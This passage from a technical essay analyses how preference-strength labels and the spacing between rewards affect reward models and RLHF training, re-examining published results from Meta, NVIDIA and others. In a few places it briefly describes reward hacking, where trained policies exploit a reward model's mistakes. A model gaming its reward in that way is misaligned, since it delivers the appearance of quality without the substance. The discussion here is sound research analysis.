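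If a developer counts errors on strong preferences more heavily, the evaluation also needs numeric codes, and the choice of codes can change which model scores better. Suppose model X wrongly ranks 50 "slightly better" pairs, 20 "better" pairs and 5 "significantly better" pairs, while model Y wrongly ranks 35, 20 and 12. Y makes fewer errors, 67 against 75. With the codes 1, 2, 3 as weights, X has the lower total, 105 against 111. With 2, 3, 4, which are also one apart, Y has the lower total, 178 against 180. Reporting accuracy separately at each level, as Meta did for Llama 2, avoids the problem.

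### Margins in Llama 2 and Llama 3

Meta trained Llama 2's helpfulness reward model without a margin and with each of its two sets of margins, then measured accuracy on held-out helpfulness comparisons.

| Margins, from lowest to highest level | Negligibly better / unsure | Slightly better | Better | Significantly better | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.5% | 59.8% | 66.9% | 79.1% | 62.5% |
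| 0, 1/3, 2/3, 1 | 55.0% | 60.4% | 67.3% | 80.4% | 63.0% |
| 0, 1, 2, 3 | 54.3% | 60.5% | 67.5% | 80.7% | 62.9% |

The larger margins raised accuracy by 1.6 points at the top level but only 0.4 points on average. At the lowest level, they were slightly less accurate than no margin and 0.7 points less accurate than the smaller margins. Meta described this as a gain on easily separated pairs and a loss on similar ones.

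The gradients may explain this. At a reward gap of 0, a margin of 3 raises the size of the loss gradient with respect to the gap from 0.50 to 0.95 for a "significantly better" pair. For a "negligibly better" pair, which has a margin of 0, it stays at 0.50. The margin therefore acts partly as a weight, giving close pairs relatively less influence on the parameters that all pairs share.

An average gain of half a point is hard to distinguish from noise. Meta held out 1,000 comparisons from each weekly batch, or at most 14,000 over the whole project. If two models disagreed on 10% of those pairs, the standard error of the difference in their accuracy would be about 0.3 points, and variation between training runs would add to that.

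The model trained without a margin also helps to explain the uneven steps in Meta's accuracy figures. In the final reward model, the top step in log-odds was more than twice the step below it, possibly because of the margin. The three steps are 0.22, 0.31 and 0.63 without a margin, and 0.25, 0.30 and 0.70 with the larger margins. Most of the unevenness therefore appears even without a margin, although it could still come from the model being better at judging pairs with an obvious winner.

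Because Meta's two sets of margins are both evenly spaced, the ablation tests only how large the margins should be. An unevenly spaced set, such as 0, 1, 2, 6 rescaled to the same average, would have tested the spacing.

Meta dropped the margin for Llama 3. The margin may have become less useful because a larger dataset contains more similar pairs on which annotators disagree, and their disagreement already gives the plain loss information about the size of the gap. Meta used the strength levels only to choose which pairs to train on, merging the top two levels and discarding the rest. This left a single level, so any margin would have been the same for every pair.

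### NVIDIA's comparison of three losses

Wang and colleagues trained reward models on 6,766 pairs from HelpSteer2-Preference with the plain, margin and scaled losses, coding preference strength as 1, 2 or 3. They started from either Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct or a rating model, which they had made by training that same Llama model to predict helpfulness ratings from 0 to 4.

The reward models were tested on RewardBench, a public set of 2,985 prompts, each with a chosen and a rejected answer. Its Chat category has 358 pairs of good and bad answers, and Chat-Hard has 456 pairs in which the difference is subtler. Safety has 740 pairs that compare refusing an unsafe request with complying. Reasoning has 447 mathematics pairs and 984 coding pairs, with the two subjects weighted equally in the category score. The overall score is the average of the four category scores.

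| Starting point | Loss | Chat | Chat-Hard | Safety | Reasoning | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct | Plain | 97.5 | 80.3 | 90.5 | 97.9 | 91.5 |
| | Margin | 98.0 | 78.5 | 94.6 | 94.8 | 91.5 |
| | Scaled | 97.8 | 83.5 | 93.2 | 96.0 | 92.7 |
| Rating model | No further training | 97.2 | 84.2 | 94.6 | 95.8 | 93.0 |
| | Plain | 98.9 | 82.9 | 93.7 | 95.4 | 92.7 |
| | Margin | 98.3 | 83.8 | 94.0 | 95.8 | 93.0 |
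| | Scaled | 98.0 | 85.7 | 94.3 | 96.7 | 93.7 |

The scaled loss had the highest overall score from both starting points and was the only loss that improved on the rating model. Wang and colleagues conclude that the scaled loss makes the most effective use of the strength labels.

The weighted loss's lead over the plain loss was most consistent in Chat-Hard, at 3.2 points from one starting point and 2.8 from the other, or about 15 and 13 pairs. This is slightly surprising, because weights of 1, 2 and 3 concentrate training on pairs with large differences, while Chat-Hard consists of pairs with subtle ones. The result fits the idea that the weights help by reducing the influence of unreliable "slightly better" labels. A developer could test this by comparing weights of 1, 2, 3 with weights of 1, 2, 2, which reduce the influence of the weakest labels in the same way but give the top two levels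 equal weight.

Chat-Hard also partly measures agreement with GPT-4, because three of its subsets use GPT-4's judgements to decide which answer counts as better. When Wang and colleagues compared their best model with a leading competitor, the two were within 2.2 points on each subset with human labels, but theirs was 10.8 to 19.2 points behind on the subsets labelled by GPT-4. A difference of a dozen pairs between models trained with different losses could therefore partly reflect which model agrees more with GPT-4.

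The margin loss and the plain loss both scored 91.5 overall when training started from Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, but the margin loss scored 4.1 points higher in Safety and 3.1 points lower in Reasoning. HelpSteer2-Preference contains no unsafe content, so its strength labels give no direct information about when to refuse. The Safety difference is probably a side effect of training on pairs without unsafe content, and it was only 0.3 points when training started from the rating model. The margin's effect on Chat-Hard changed sign between the two starting points.

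Other choices changed the score about as much as the loss did. When training started from the rating model, switching from the plain to the scaled loss raised the score by 1.0 point. Keeping the pairs on which annotators' labels varied too widely lowered the scaled model's score by 1.0 point, and using all the labels for each pair instead of the closest three lowered it by another 0.4. Only 42 training prompts shared wording with RewardBench, but removing them lowered the score from 93.7 to 93.3. The overlap may explain part of that drop, but the difference between the margin and plain losses from the same starting point was even smaller.

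NVIDIA's model selection adds to the uncertainty. For each loss, the researchers tried three learning rates, evaluated up to four saved versions of each model on RewardBench and reported the highest score. Each figure in the table may therefore be the best of as many as 12 scores on the same test. Every loss benefits equally from this, but all the scores are somewhat too high, and there is no unused test set to confirm the ranking.

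#### Language models trained on the same pairs

Wang and colleagues also used the three losses for direct preference optimisation. They evaluated the resulting language models on three tests in which a version of GPT-4 judges the answers. Arena Hard, the test that most resembles difficult real use, compares the models' answers to 500 demanding user prompts with those of an older GPT-4 model.

| Training | MT Bench (out of 10) | AlpacaEval 2.0 win rate, with standard error | Arena Hard win rate, with 95% interval |
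|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct before training | 8.22 | 38.1 (0.9) | 55.7 |
| Direct preference optimisation, plain | 8.66 | 40.4 (1.7) | 52.8 (50.1 to 55.5) |
| Direct preference optimisation, margin | 8.58 | 41.1 (1.7) | 52.6 (49.9 to 55.4) |
| Direct preference optimisation, scaled | 8.74 | 41.0 (1.7) | 52.9 (50.5 to 56.0) |
| PPO | 8.74 | 43.8 (1.8) | 58.6 (55.7 to 61.1) |
| REINFORCE | 8.98 | 57.6 (1.7) | 85.0 (83.5 to 86.5) |

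On Arena Hard, the scores for the three losses are within 0.3 points of one another, with intervals about 5 points wide, and all three are below the score of the model before training. On AlpacaEval, the margin version leads by 0.1 points. The researchers nonetheless name the scaled version as the best and take this as a sign that modelling preference strength matters. Only its MT Bench score supports that ranking. MT Bench has 80 two-part questions, and the researchers also used it to choose which saved version of each model to report.

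The last two rows show that the training method mattered more. REINFORCE beat PPO by 26 points on Arena Hard, although both reinforcement-learning algorithms used the same reward model. That model was the scaled one started from the rating model, with a further adjustment to its weights that brought it to 94.1 on RewardBench. NVIDIA did not run either algorithm with the plain or margin reward model, so these results cannot show whether the scaled loss produces a better reward for reinforcement learning.

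### Learned thresholds against codes chosen by hand

Afsharrad and colleagues compared more methods on smaller models. They started from three language models with 7 to 8 billion parameters (Llama-3.1, Mistral and Zephyr) and trained each on HelpSteer2 and on HelpSteer3. Three methods used hand-chosen codes as margins, weights or soft labels. The other three learned thresholds: the likelihood loss with mirrored thresholds, the same loss with six separate thresholds, and the all-threshold loss.

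Every model was evaluated on RewardBench and on RM-Bench, which tests whether a reward model can find subtle errors and ignore differences in style. Three base models, two datasets and two benchmarks give 12 settings. The averages below are calculated from the published scores.

| Method | Average on RM-Bench | Average on RewardBench | Settings in which it came first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood, mirrored thresholds | 63.8% | 78.5% | 7 |
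| Weights | 62.0% | 76.8% | 2 |
| Margins | 62.8% | 75.4% | 1 |
| All-threshold | 60.7% | 75.3% | 1 |
| Likelihood, separate thresholds | 60.1% | 75.1% | 0 |
| Soft labels | 59.9% | 73.8% | 1 |

The mirrored likelihood came first in seven of the 12 settings. If all six methods were equally good, each would come first in about two, so this is some evidence in its favour. Its average lead over the three older methods is 1.8 to 4.3 points, close to the 2 to 5% that the paper claims. But its average lead is only 0.2 points over the best older method in each setting, which a developer could find by trying all three. Against that method, it ranged from 3.9 points behind to 4.1 points ahead.

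The 12 settings also come from only six trained models per method, each tested on both benchmarks. The same method scored best on both benchmarks for only two of the six combinations of base model and dataset. Every training run used the same random seed. Kaufmann and colleagues' baseline runs had a standard deviation of 2.7 points, which suggests how much a single run can vary.

On average, the other two threshold methods did worse than margins and weights chosen by hand, which suggests that learning the spacing isn't the main advantage. The gap between mirrored and separate thresholds is especially hard to explain, since the model with separate thresholds has only three more numbers to fit. Afsharrad and colleagues suggest that the mirrored version scored higher because human preferences are symmetric. But if they are, the model with separate thresholds should have learned nearly mirrored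 ones and scored about the same, apart from a little overfitting. It scored 3.5 points lower on average and 7.9 points lower in one setting, which suggests a problem in training the separate thresholds or a lot of noise.

The treatment of ties could have helped the ordinal models on HelpSteer2, where about 22% of the labels are 0 after averaging. The ordinal models train on these pairs as ties, whereas the margin and scaled losses can only use pairs in which one response is preferred. If the margin and scaled models skipped the ties, the ordinal models had about 28% more training data. A fairer comparison would use the same pairs for every method or include a plain loss with the target probability for ties set to 50%.

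The main comparison includes no model trained on the plain loss, so it cannot show whether any of the six methods is better than ignoring preference strength. It also does not confirm NVIDIA's ranking of the older losses, because weights beat margins in five of the six comparisons on RewardBench but in only two of the six on RM-Bench.

All the methods were weak on RM-Bench's mathematics pairs, where every model scored between 50% and 59% and guessing would give 50%. Most coding scores were in a similar range. On the benchmark's hard pairs, in which the worse answer has the more elaborate style, the reward models got fewer than half right in 34 of 36 cases, so they tended to favour style over substance. The choice of loss made little difference to this.

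### Predicting how strong a preference is

A model with thresholds can also predict the strength level itself, which seems to test spacing more directly than accuracy does. On HelpSteer2, the mirrored likelihood predicted the level much better than frozen models with thresholds added afterwards. Afsharrad and colleagues also report that on HelpSteer3 validation data it predicted the exact level about 55% of the time and came within one level about 85% of the time.

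A useful baseline for these figures is how well very simple predictors would do, which depends on the mix of labels. According to Wang and colleagues, about 22% of HelpSteer2's combined labels are ties and 33% are "slightly better" for one answer or the other. The mean and standard deviation they give imply that roughly 28% are "better" and 17% "much better". The baseline can be calculated from these percentages by assuming that the test pairs have the same mix.

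| Predictor on HelpSteer2 | Exact level | Within one level | Within two levels | Average error in levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen scaled model | 10.9% | 37.1% | 44.0% | 2.67 |
| Frozen margin model | 16.1% | 48.7% | 59.6% | 2.18 |
| Frozen soft-label model | 12.9% | 47.8% | 78.1% | 1.73 |
| Always "tie" | 22% | 55% | 83% | 1.40 |
| Right winner 82% of the time, always "slightly better" | 27% | 72% | 92% | 1.12 |
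| Likelihood with mirrored thresholds | 29.7% | 72.5% | 92.9% | 1.06 |

Labelling every pair a tie would beat all three frozen models on every measure. This may be partly because the models' thresholds were fitted to training pairs, where reward gaps are wider, but a model that usually picks the right winner should not do worse than a constant guess.

A mismatch of signs is one possible cause. The paper's appendix defines each gap for the frozen models as the reward of the preferred answer minus the reward of the rejected one. The labels, however, run from −3 to 3 according to the order in which the answers appeared. If the gaps were calculated as the appendix describes, a correct prediction would have a positive gap even for a pair labelled −3, and gaps and labels would have opposite signs for almost half of the pairs that have a winner. The training results suggest that the actual calculation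 was different. The frozen margin model came within two levels of the label on 95.7% of the training pairs, and mismatched signs would limit that figure to about 92%. On the test pairs, though, the frozen scaled model was wrong by three levels or more 56% of the time, which is hard to explain by badly placed thresholds alone. Until someone checks the code, the frozen models' results are weak evidence that thresholds and rewards have to be trained together.

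The mirrored likelihood does better than a constant guess, but the fifth row of the table shows that a predictor with no information about strength could get almost the same results by picking the right winner 82% of the time and calling every preference "slightly better". The likelihood model may do better than this predictor on strength and worse on winners, but the summary figures don't show whether it does. A developer could assess strength separately by keeping only the pairs for which the model predicts the right winner and checking how often it tells "slightly better" from "much better".

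The figures on HelpSteer3 may be higher for a similar reason. Its labels for general, science and coding prompts cluster at "better" for one answer or the other, so a model that often predicts "better" for the preferred answer would match the label exactly more often than on HelpSteer2.

### The size of the errors

In one experiment, Afsharrad and colleagues compare an ordinal model, trained with the mirrored likelihood, with a plain Bradley-Terry model. They trained both on HelpSteer2, starting from Llama-3.1-8B, and looked at the RewardBench pairs that each ranked wrongly. The plain model made 433 errors, in which the rejected answer scored 3.827 higher on average. The ordinal model made 282, with an average gap of 0.501. They describe the smaller gap as an 87% reduction in the severity of errors and argue that the ordinal model is less likely to mislead reinforcement learning.

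The comparison depends on a reward of 1 being the same amount in both models, which the training loss doesn't guarantee. A plain model can keep widening the reward gap on pairs whose winner it already predicts, whereas the ordinal method's penalty on large thresholds also keeps its rewards small. On held-out pairs, the ordinal model's average reward settled between about 0 and 2 for chosen answers and between −1 and −2 for rejected ones. NVIDIA's best scaled model, by contrast, gave rewards from −33.5 to 2.7 on RewardBench answers.

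Dividing all the plain model's rewards by 7.6 would lower its average error to 0.50 and its largest errors from about 20 to about 2.6, without changing any rankings. The ordinal model's largest errors were about 2.5. Measured by average and largest error, the difference in severity between the two models is almost exactly what a change of unit would produce.

A fair comparison would first put both models' rewards in the same unit. The developer could use held-out pairs to fit one scaling factor for each model, so that the model's reward gaps match the log-odds of the observed choices as closely as possible, and then compare the errors. A quicker check would be to divide each model's average error by its average gap on correctly ranked pairs.

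The difference in the number of errors does not depend on units, but it conflicts with the paper's main results. For the same method, dataset and base model, those results give scores of 94.1% in Chat, 72.8% in Chat-Hard, 89.7% in Safety and 80.4% in Reasoning. The first three scores imply 21, 124 and 76 errors, a total of 221. If the model made 282 errors, only 61 would be left for the 1,431 Reasoning pairs, too few for a score of 80.4%.

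A Reasoning score of 80.4% implies many more errors than that. The score gives mathematics and coding equal weight, and mathematics has fewer pairs, so there would be fewest errors if every coding pair were right and mathematics accuracy were 60.8%. Even then, there would be 175 errors in mathematics and 396 in total, including those outside Reasoning. If accuracy were the same in both subjects, the total would be about 500.

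The most likely explanation is that the error analysis used a different saved version of the model from the main results. The paper has more than one version, since it gives two sets of RM-Bench scores for this setting, with Safety scores of 90.7% and 87.3%. If the version in the main results made at least 396 errors, it made at most 9% fewer than the plain model's 433, and may have made more than the plain model. The only published comparison between this method and the plain loss is therefore much less certain than the reported 35% reduction suggests.

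### Changing the strength but keeping the winner

The experiments on noisy labels provide better evidence of what RewardBench measures. Afsharrad and colleagues changed a fraction of the HelpSteer2 training labels, then trained reward models with the mirrored likelihood on the resulting data. They either moved each affected label one level up or down at random, or replaced it with one of the seven labels chosen at random.

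| Share of labels changed | Moved by one level | Replaced at random |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 84.3% | 84.3% |
| 25% | 82.8% | 80.4% |
| 50% | 82.9% | 75.7% |
| 75% | 80.8% | 72.2% |
| 100% | 84.6% | 53.2% |

Moving a label by one level can turn "slightly better" into a tie, but it never reverses a preference. Replacing a label at random reverses the preference three times in seven if the original label names a winner. Replacing a quarter of the labels reversed only about 11% of the preferences but lowered accuracy by 3.9 points. Moving every label by one level reversed no preferences and did not lower accuracy. The benchmark score seems to depend mainly on whether the training labels name the right winner.

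Learned thresholds could absorb a consistent bias, such as an annotator who always chooses one level too high. The one-level changes here have no such bias, because they are equally likely to go up or down. The paper nevertheless calls them "systematic" and suggests that the thresholds absorbed them.

These changes also leave some information about strength in the data. After the change, "slightly better" labels still average 1, "better" labels average 2, and "much better" labels average 2.5 because they cannot go above 3. The model could have learned the correct order of strengths from these averages. The experiment shows that RewardBench accuracy does not require precise levels, but it does not show whether the levels help at all.

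The results for the one-level changes also give a rough estimate of the noise between training runs. The five scores have a standard deviation of 1.5 points. If the changes had no real effect, this spread would be noise, and the difference between two single runs would have a standard deviation of about 2.1 points, slightly more than the mirrored likelihood's average lead over margins or weights. In the Reasoning category, accuracy was 72.6% with three quarters of the labels changed and 88.1% with all of them changed, a difference that is hard to attribute to the labels.

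A cleaner test would keep the winner of every pair and randomly shuffle the strength levels between pairs. This would preserve the number of labels at each level but remove any information the levels carried about the answers. If a margin or scaled loss were as accurate with shuffled levels as with the real ones, its advantage over the plain loss would have to come from something else, such as less overfitting. Kaufmann and colleagues found such an effect when random rankings beat their main baseline on test pairs from the same dataset. Running the test on models trained with the codes 1, 2, 3 and 1, 2, 6 would also show whether a difference between the codings depends on what annotators meant by the levels.

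## When the size of a reward gap affects the trained model

Whether the spacing of the rewards matters for the language model depends on how the developer uses the reward model. Pairwise accuracy cannot show whether it matters.

| Use of the reward model | What has to be right |
|---|---|
| Keeping the best of several answers to one prompt | The order of those answers |
| Keeping every answer above a cut-off, or sorting prompts by difficulty | The order of answers to different prompts too |
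| Reinforcement learning with a penalty | The size of each gap, relative to β |
| Choosing between a safe option and a gamble | The ratios between gaps, as attitudes to gambles determine them |
| Adding a helpfulness reward to a safety reward | The gaps in both rewards, in a common unit |

Bradley-Terry training does not support the uses in the second row, because the reward's zero point can differ between prompts. *Controlling Sharpening in LLM Post-Training* (2026) notes that a low average reward identifies a hard prompt only if all rewards have the same fixed range, as when the reward is the fraction of tests a program passes.

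### Choosing among answers to one prompt

Keeping the highest-scoring of several answers requires only what Sun and Shen call order consistency. A learned reward r̂ has this property if, for any two answers A and B with different true rewards r,

(r̂(A) − r̂(B)) × (r(A) − r(B)) > 0

The product of the learned gap and the true gap is positive whenever the two have the same sign, whatever their sizes. Sun and Shen argue that a learned reward whose gaps have the same sign as the true gaps is sufficient for optimisation by sampling and for contextual bandits, where a system sees a situation and picks one of several options.

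Nobody observes the true rewards, so Sun and Shen train the reward model to agree with annotators' noisy choices. They prove that this also recovers most of the true order if annotators are more reliable when the true difference is larger. Their strongest guarantee requires annotators to be right at least 91% of the time on nearly all pairs. OpenAI's labellers agreed with each other about 73% of the time, which implies that each was right about 84% of the time if their errors were independent and equally common on every pair. Sun and Shen's argument that order is enough is sound for this use, but their strongest guarantee requires more accurate labels than most developers have.

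The level coding affects which answer wins only by changing the order that the reward model learns.

### Reinforcement learning with a penalty

Spacing matters directly when the developer penalises distance from the starting model. Let π₀(y) be the probability that the starting model writes answer y, and π(y) the probability after training. For one prompt, the objective is the average, over answers drawn from π, of

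r(y) − β log(π(y) / π₀(y))

At the best policy, moving a little probability from one answer to another cannot improve the objective. This requires the expression above to have the same value for every answer. Solving for π gives

π(y) = π₀(y) × exp(r(y) / β) / Z

where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. For two answers A and B with reward gap d, it follows that

log(π(A) / π(B)) = log(π₀(A) / π₀(B)) + d / β

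Training therefore adds the reward gap, divided by β, to the log-odds of writing A rather than B. Multiplying every reward by 10 has the same effect as dividing β by 10, so a developer can correct a badly chosen unit by retuning β. Retuning can't correct the relative sizes of the gaps, because β scales them all by the same factor. The next table shows the best policy for three answers that the starting model writes equally often.

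| β | Probabilities with rewards 0, 1, 2 | Probabilities with rewards 0, 1, 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.27, 0.33, 0.40 | 0.25, 0.30, 0.45 |
| 1 | 0.09, 0.24, 0.67 | 0.04, 0.11, 0.84 |
| 0.2 | 0.00, 0.01, 0.99 | 0.00, 0.00, 1.00 |

With β = 1, raising the best answer's reward from 2 to 3 more than halves the probability of the middle answer, even though the middle answer's reward has not changed. With β = 0.2, the best answer gets almost all the probability whether its reward is 2 or 3.

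Developers often use a small β. *Quantile Reward Policy Optimization* (Matrenok, Moalla and Gulcehre, 2025) describes values of 0.1 or less as useful for its method. Reward spacing can still matter at these values when the starting model very rarely writes excellent answers. Suppose it writes the best answer once in a million attempts and an ordinary one otherwise. With β = 0.1, a reward gap of 1 multiplies the odds of the best answer by about 22,000, which raises its probability to only 2%. A gap of 2 raises it to 99.8%.

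Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, argue that log-odds rewards are spaced wrongly for this objective. Suppose people prefer one answer to a good reference answer 99% of the time, and another 99.9% of the time. The reward gap between the two is 2.3, so with β = 1 training multiplies the odds of the second over the first by 10, although a reader would hardly notice the difference. Wang and colleagues propose training on log σ(r − r_ref) instead, where r_ref is the reward of the reference answer. This keeps the order of the answers but shrinks gaps above the reference, so the factor of 10 becomes 1.01. A margin in the reward model's loss instead keeps widening gaps that are already wide.

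### Normalising rewards within a group

Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a widely used reinforcement-learning method, samples several answers to each prompt and converts their rewards into advantages:

advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

The advantage determines how strongly training raises or lowers the probability of an answer.

| Rewards in the group | Advantages |
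|---|---|
| 0, 1, 2 | −1.22, 0, 1.22 |
| 100, 110, 120 | −1.22, 0, 1.22 |
| 0, 1, 3 | −1.07, −0.27, 1.34 |

Subtracting the group's mean reward and dividing by its standard deviation removes the scale's zero and unit, but uneven spacing remains. Training neither raises nor lowers the probability of the middle answer in the first two groups, but lowers it in the third. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) notes that in a group of two, the division leaves only the sign of the gap. Spacing therefore has no effect in groups of that size.

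GRPO normalises rewards separately within each prompt's group of answers, which also removes differences in strength between prompts. Rewards of 0, 0.1 and 0.2 give the same advantages as 0, 1 and 2. A reward model may have learned from strength labels that one prompt's answers differ trivially and another's differ dangerously, but GRPO gives both prompts advantages of the same overall size.

Leaving out the division preserves the size of the reward gap. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) reports that this improved both the quality and the variety of answers with a Bradley-Terry-style reward. Its explanation is that the division magnifies noise when rewards are close together. On mathematics problems with rewards of 0 or 1, the division made little difference.

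The division can also change what training optimizes, because the divisor varies from group to group. *AlphaBet* (2026) trains models to forecast events, using scoring rules that reward honest probabilities most on average. With the division, the models' stated probabilities became too extreme, but an evaluation based only on accuracy would have missed this because the models picked the most likely outcome about as accurately as before.

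Some methods replace the rewards with ranks. *InfAlign* (Balashankar, Sun and colleagues, 2024) scores each answer by the share of the starting model's answers to the same prompt that it beats, counting a tie as half. The three equally likely answers then score 1/6, 1/2 and 5/6, whether their original rewards were 0, 1, 2 or 0, 1, 3. Matrenok and colleagues use a similar score.

Using ranks avoids relying on the reward model's spacing, but the gap between two answers then depends on how many of the starting model's answers fall between them. If one answer in a thousand gave dangerous advice, its score could be less than 0.001 below that of a poor but harmless answer.

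### Experiments that change the shape of the reward

In *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) trained a 2-billion-parameter language model using PPO with several transformations of the reward. The table shows how often an AI judge preferred the trained model's answers to the starting model's, adjusted for length.

| Reward used in training | Win rate |
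|---|---|
| Unchanged | 0.1% |
| Rescaled by its running mean and standard deviation | 0.03% |
| Rescaled by its running minimum and maximum | 67.0% |
| Log-sigmoid of the gap to a reference | 47.6% |
| Sigmoid of the gap to a reference | 70.8% |

Both rescalings keep the relative spacing of the rewards at any given moment, but the model trained with minimum-maximum rescaling usually beat the starting model, while the other almost always lost to it. The difference in unit is probably the reason. Minimum-maximum rescaling keeps rewards between 0 and 1, while the other method allows larger rewards, which make the fixed penalty relatively weaker and let the model move further towards answers that exploit the reward model's mistakes. In a separate test, raising the penalty coefficient from 0.01 to 0.1 also improved the win rate. A change of unit accounts for most of the difference between the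 worst and best results, and the remaining 4 points or so might come from the sigmoid's shape.

The sigmoid helped less under GRPO than under PPO. Fu and colleagues attribute this to GRPO's lack of a critic. PPO trains this second network to predict rewards, and very large rewards can destabilise it. GRPO also removes the unit of the reward, which would reduce the benefit too.

A fair test of the reward's shape should therefore compare language models that have moved equally far from the starting model. Wang, Nagpal and colleagues made this comparison by training with a range of penalties. At every distance, the log-sigmoid reward produced a higher win rate than the raw reward under two separate evaluator models. It also reduced shortcuts such as formatting answers as lists and telling users to consult a professional. This is the clearest evidence here that changing the gaps between rewards,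 while keeping the rewards in the same order, changes the trained model.

*GOPO* (Choi, Saha and colleagues, 2026) compares rank-based advantages with GRPO's usual ones on three sizes of language model. For each prompt, the method samples eight answers, gives the best an advantage of 2 and the worst −2, and spaces the others evenly between them. An AI judge preferred the rank-trained models at most stages of training, and these models reached GRPO's final validation reward in fewer steps. However, eight evenly spaced numbers from −2 to 2 have a standard deviation of 1.31, compared with 1 under GRPO, so the rewards carry more weight relative to the KL penalty. Choi and colleagues note that ranks produce larger updates and move the model away from the previous policy faster. Rescaling the rank-based advantages to a standard deviation of 1 would show how much of the gain comes from their spacing.

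These experiments transform the output of a finished reward model, so they don't isolate the effect of how strength levels are coded, which changes what the reward model learns. NVIDIA's policy experiments for HelpSteer2-Preference don't isolate it either, because both reinforcement-learning runs used the same reward model. A direct test would be to train reward models on the same pairs with the levels coded differently, for example as 1, 2, 3 and as 1, 2, 6, put their rewards in a common unit, and compare the resulting language models at equal distances from the starting model.

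### Gambles between answers

A language model draws its answers at random, so each policy is a gamble over answers. Leaving the penalty aside, suppose the worst, middle and best answers have rewards 0, 1 and 2. A policy that always gives the middle answer has an average reward of 1, and so does a policy that gives the worst or the best answer with equal probability. If the best answer's reward is 3 instead, the second policy averages 1.5, which is higher than the first. The order of the answers is the same in both cases, so order alone cannot determine which policy is better.

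Kaufmann and colleagues give the example of a system choosing between a reliably mediocre action and one that is usually good but occasionally catastrophic. If people only slightly prefer the good outcome to the mediocre one, the system should probably choose the mediocre action, but a strong preference could justify the risk.

Maximising average reward gives the right answer only if the averages rank gambles as the person would. Von Neumann and Morgenstern showed in the 1940s that rewards with this property exist if the person's choices between gambles satisfy certain consistency conditions, and that only their zero and unit are arbitrary. If the worst of three answers has utility 0 and the best has utility 1, the middle answer's utility is the chance of getting the best answer, with the worst otherwise, that the person considers as good as getting the middle answer for certain. That chance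 is one half for rewards of 0, 1, 2 and one third for rewards of 0, 1, 3.

Strength labels involve no gambles. Daniel Ellsberg argued in *Classic and Current Notions of "Measurable Utility"* (1954) that utility derived from gambles differs from the older concept of utility as strength of preference, and that measurements of the two need not agree. James Dyer and Rakesh Sarin made the distinction precise by representing strength of preference with a value function v in *Measurable Multiattribute Value Functions* (1979) and writing utility under risk as a function of that value, u = f(v), in *Relative Risk Aversion* (1982). The curvature of f describes the person's attitude to risk after accounting for strength of preference.

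For example, someone may feel that the three answers are evenly spaced, so that v is 0, 1 and 2, but choose between gambles according to u = √v. The middle answer then has a utility of 1, while an even gamble between the worst and best answers averages 0.71. This person would need a 71% chance of the best answer before accepting the gamble. So even if strength levels were evenly spaced, the codes 1, 2, 3 could give the wrong rewards for a policy that maximises average reward.

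Some hold that strengths of preference match the utilities inferred from choices between gambles, once the outcomes are fully described. John Broome defends a version of this view, called Bernoulli's hypothesis, in *Weighing Goods* (1991). Someone who prefers a certain middle answer to an even gamble between the best and worst answers may expect to feel disappointed if they gamble and get the worst one. That outcome is worse than getting the worst answer without having given up the middle one. If its value includes the disappointment, strengths of preference may explain the refusal to gamble without a separate attitude to risk.

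This explanation applies less readily to a chat assistant, because each user sees one answer and doesn't know about the gamble behind it. If the assistant has millions of users, the even gamble gives half of them the worst answer and half the best. A developer who prefers to give everyone the middle answer may care about fairness between users as much as about risk.

### Adding helpfulness and safety

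Developers often train separate reward models for helpfulness and safety, then add the two rewards. Suppose the reward gaps equal the level codes and the total is helpfulness + w × safety. The developer would accept an answer that is slightly less safe if it is slightly more helpful, but would reject one that is significantly less safe even if it is significantly more helpful. If both scales use the codes 1, 2, 3, the first judgement requires w < 1 and the second requires w > 1, so no weight satisfies both. If safety uses the codes 1, 2, 6 instead, a weight of 0.8 satisfies both. The slight loss of safety then lowers the total by 0.8 while the gain in helpfulness raises it by 1, and the significant loss lowers it by 4.8 while the gain raises it by 3.

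The weight on safety multiplies every safety gap by the same amount, while the spacing between levels determines how the trade-off between safety and the other scores changes from one level to the next. Spacing therefore matters even when the totals are used only to pick the best of several answers, because the order of the answers on each scale does not determine the order of their totals.

Wang, Nagpal and colleagues show that when log-odds are summed, a high score on one quality can offset a weakness in another. Suppose one answer beats the reference 90% of the time on both helpfulness and safety, and another does so 99% of the time on one and 45% on the other. Each answer's log-odds add up to 4.4. After the log-sigmoid transformation, the totals are the logarithms of 0.81 and 0.45, so with β = 1 training favours the balanced answer by a factor of 1.8. If judgements of helpfulness and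 safety are independent, 0.81 and 0.45 are the probabilities that each answer is good in both respects. In experiments with PPO and with choosing the best of up to 191 answers, the transformed sum beat the starting model's median on both qualities more often than the best of several weighted sums of the raw rewards. A badly chosen weight is therefore unlikely to explain the result.

In *Utility-inspired Reward Transformations Improve Reinforcement Learning Training of Language Models*, Maura-Rivero, Nagpal and colleagues (2025) changed only the safety reward. They doubled it below a threshold and made it grow logarithmically above that threshold. Excluding ties, an AI judge preferred the resulting model to one trained on the plain sum of the rewards in 75% of comparisons on harmlessness and 52% on helpfulness. Doubling low safety rewards also gives safety more weight, so giving safety a larger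 weight in an ordinary sum might have produced part of the gain.

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) explains that when GRPO normalises the sum of several rewards, the reward that varies most dominates, and that a method called GDPO avoids this by normalising each reward separately before adding them. In *GDPO* (2026), a model learning to call software tools received one reward for correctness and another for format. Compared with GRPO, GDPO raised average accuracy from 30.2% to 32.8% and correct formatting from 76.3% to 80.7%.

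Separate normalisation is riskier for safety because it changes how much safety counts relative to helpfulness from prompt to prompt. If the sampled answers to a question about bread dough are almost equally safe, it enlarges their tiny safety differences until they count as much as large differences in helpfulness. If the answers to another prompt include a dangerous one, it shrinks the safety gap to the same scale. A developer who wants a consistent trade-off between safety and helpfulness has to keep both rewards in fixed units across prompts.
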